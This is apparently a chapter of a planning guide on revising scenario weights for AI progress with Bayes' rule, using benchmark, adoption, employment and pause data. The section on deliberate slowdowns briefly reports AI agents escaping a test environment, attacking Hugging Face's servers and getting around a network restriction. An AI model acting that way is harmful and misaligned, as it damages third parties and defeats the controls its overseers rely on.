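Suppose models that set a new record on a test appear at random, once every three months on average. Six months without a record would then happen about 14 per cent of the time even if progress continued as usual. Suppose also that such a gap would happen 90 per cent of the time in a plateau, and that the planner starts with a 10 per cent weight on a plateau. If companies were training and releasing models normally and the test still had room for higher scores, the gap raises that weight to about 42 per cent.

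If a well-known pause makes a half-year of flat scores 60 per cent likely even without a plateau, the weight on a plateau rises only from 10 to 14 per cent. It stays at 10 if the test had reached its ceiling, because scores would have been flat with or without a plateau. Before revising the weight, the planner should find out whether developers kept training, whether harder tests show the same result, and whether an old model with new tools does as well as a new one.

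METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time had such a ceiling in 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at "at least 16 hours", and warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A planner could not have learned from that measure whether later models were better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

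### Capability in 2025 and 2026

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI reports as the trend since September 2024.

METR's figures rose faster than the OECD's trend. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about three and a half hours. A 40-hour working week is about 11 times as long, so the figure doubled about every 3.7 months between the two models. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Each doubling takes seven months in the OECD's "continues" class, so a year that is on trend at the faster rate could count as acceleration under the OECD's. The planner should write down which trend she means before she sees the result.

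ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, shows how much scores depend on the test set-up. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and 30 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A planner tracking progress should compare July's 30 per cent with September's 62.7 per cent, and start looking for a replacement test, since scores with one of the two set-ups can barely rise any further.

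All three measures give strong evidence against a stall since 2025, but they mostly use tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's update also tested judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

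Results from real work are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI completes 80 per cent of tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from test scores are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR compared AI with skilled programmers who often weren't specialists in the task. Naam says a specialist might need only a tenth of the time, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

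Naam also argues that real-work performance at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on test scores. OpenAI's own figures make that less clear. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

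Both can be right, because Naam's figures measure the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AI may be succeeding more often at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Firms that need reliable results might therefore adopt AI slowly even as it improves, which is a reason to keep substantial weight on slow diffusion.

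### Evidence of acceleration

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Infobae, it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

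Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement. But further automation could make METR's estimate too low.

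The data also look different depending on which models you include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but thinks that adding models Anthropic had not released makes that reading untenable. A planner who relies on public models may therefore learn of an acceleration months late.

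The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If spending explains most of the acceleration, progress could slow again when budgets stop growing, whereas an acceleration driven by AI itself might continue.

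Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) shows how to revise a view in parts. After reading METR's findings, he thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed had ruled out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but it had not ruled out a shortage later. He adds that people who accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused it must believe that AI progress has become easier in some other way.

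In the illustrative revision, acceleration ended with 17 per cent and continuation with 64, or odds of about one to four. A planner who thought METR's finding three times as likely under acceleration as under continuation would raise those odds to about four to five. A smaller factor such as 1.5, which gives odds of about two to five, is easier to defend because so much of the evidence is redacted and the capability scores come from some of the same models.

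### Use and economic effect

"Adoption" can refer to very different measures. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, but that businesses' use of AI agents was still in single digits in nearly every department. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* cites an adoption figure of 88 per cent from the same index. Planners who want to track diffusion need to follow the same question for years, even if it is imperfect.

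The US Census Bureau's survey of firms meets that condition. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate of six points a year, it would pass 50 per cent in about 2031 and 80 per cent in about 2036. New technologies often spread faster once they are common, so adoption may reach these levels sooner. But the survey counts any use of AI, so the change that matters for the economy will probably come later.

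In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed at 37 per cent. Slow diffusion would produce this pattern, but so might the early years of a rapid transition, when firms are still paying to reorganise.

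In software, some of the gains from AI may be held up between coding and use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The bottleneck formula, which applies when AI speeds up only some of the work, gives the same 30 per cent rise in releases if coding makes up about 36 per cent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while the rest does not change. This match does not prove that the other work is holding releases back, and the formula cannot explain the downloads, which depend on whether anyone wants the extra software.

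Employment data are more mixed. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate for American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment there, and a Danish study found no effect on pay or hours. Hiring of young workers is still a useful early warning, though one country's figures cannot show whether the change will spread to older workers or other kinds of work.

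### Deliberate slowdowns

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

In September, after another agent got around a network restriction during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as any evaluation or use in which they operate software tools. It promised to resume training only once it had enough additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

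Short pauses barely show up in capability data. If Epoch's index rises 16 points a year, two weeks of lost progress would leave it about 0.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The planner therefore has to track pauses directly, by recording who stopped what, for how long and why. A company can also stop training one model while it keeps improving others or using them for research.

These pauses were company decisions, not laws, so they are only indirect evidence for stop-and-go regulation, but they show that developers will sometimes interrupt their own work after an accident. Voters may also restrict AI. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that Americans rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026. One rejection may only move a data centre elsewhere, but many could slow the growth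 of computing power.

### What the evidence does to the middle futures

A second illustrative calculation shows why strong capability data need not greatly reduce the weight of the middle. It replaces the OECD classes with the futures the planner has to prepare for. It counts only plateaus that have already begun and leaves out collapse to keep the arithmetic short.

| Future | Old weight | Probability of on-trend capability | Weight after capability data | Probability of a flat profit measure | Weight after both |
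|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 70 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Slow diffusion | 30 per cent | 70 per cent | 43 per cent | 70 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Stop-and-go regulation | 15 per cent | 50 per cent | 15 per cent | 70 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Rapid transition | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 37 per cent | 40 per cent | 25 per cent |

The capability data cut the plateau's weight by four-fifths, but most of it moves to slow diffusion and a rapid transition. The combined weight of the three middle futures falls only from 70 to 63 per cent. The flat profit measure then raises it to 75 per cent.

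The revised weights depend heavily on the 40 per cent in the last row. If the planner thought a flat profit measure was just as likely in the early years of a rapid transition as in the other futures, she would have no reason to change her weights, and the middle would stay at 63 per cent. One year without visible profits should therefore move the weights less than three would.

### The Stanford report on the limits to scaling

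AI100, a Stanford University project, asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. In its November 2026 report, the panel concluded that scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, had produced the main advances of the past five years but was running into limits on both. Constantin mentions a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing for the best models. The panel expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and giving AI more time to reason.

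The same panel called the pace of AI development unprecedented, which counts against reading this as evidence of a plateau. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports the panel's main conclusions, including that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. According to Mint's summary, Stanford's AI Index, an annual report from the same institute, had found a few months earlier that AI was accelerating rather than reaching a plateau.

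The panel's warning is about the inputs to AI development, while Epoch's index and METR's measure track its outputs. Developers can run short of one input and still make progress if they find a substitute, and the 2026 scores suggest they have so far. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times.

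A panel might well warn of limits to scaling even if progress were going to continue, so the warning is weak evidence for a stall. If the planner thought the warning twice as likely under a stall as under the other classes, the probability of a stall in the first example would rise from about 2 to about 4 per cent. The warning matters more to a planner who also counts later stalls, because shortages of data and money would take time to slow progress.

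AI100's economic findings fit the other data better. The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no effect in macroeconomic figures or companies' returns. Poor returns would be compatible with slow diffusion now and could cause a plateau later if investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

### Triggers and reviews

A trigger is a result that the planner has decided in advance will make her reconsider the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: that it can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and that it has largely automated more than half of AI research. A planner who has assumed a long wait would need to revise her plan if either happened.

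They also advise against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People cannot foresee the context in which a threshold will matter, and they will argue about what it means once it is crossed. But if everything is left to judgment, officials can always find a reason to wait. A reasonable compromise is to have triggers automatically start a review, and to have the planner write down her reasons if she changes nothing.

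Her triggers should cover slow futures as well as fast ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks very rapid progress is a realistic possibility in 2027, but argues that a plan is also bad if it fails when progress takes longer. The thresholds below are suggestions for a government department.

| Trigger | What to check first | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| No new record for nine months on three tests that still have room at the top | Whether a pause explains it, and whether old models with new tools do as well | Spend less on testing ever stronger systems and more on basic research and on using existing AI |
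| AI completes most software projects of several weeks, or does more than half of AI research | Whether outside testers confirm it on real work | Pay for emergency shutdown systems and review the weights every month |
| The Census share of firms using AI rises by more than 10 points in a year | Whether firms let AI finish important work unchecked | Bring forward changes to training and procurement |
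| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs falls 30 per cent behind that of their peers | Whether a recession or a change in interest rates explains it | Launch the retraining scheme |
| A government or leading developer halts training for more than three months | Whether research continues during the halt | Prepare for several months of new capability to arrive at once |

The planner can also set triggers on the weights. In the earlier example, starting the retraining scheme at once was best only if the probability of a slow future was above 50 per cent. A revision from 60 to 70 per cent would not affect that decision, but one from 52 to 45 would be a reason to reconsider the launch.

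A workable schedule has three parts. Once a month, someone records new results and any pauses, without changing the weights. Once a quarter, the planner combines the results for capability, use and economic effect and updates the weights with Bayes' rule, using probabilities she wrote down before the quarter began. Once a year, she replaces tests whose scores have reached the maximum, checks whether events have fallen outside every scenario and asks a colleague who disagrees with her for a second set of probabilities. If a trigger occurs between reviews, she holds an extra review within two weeks and doesn't count the same evidence again at the quarterly review.
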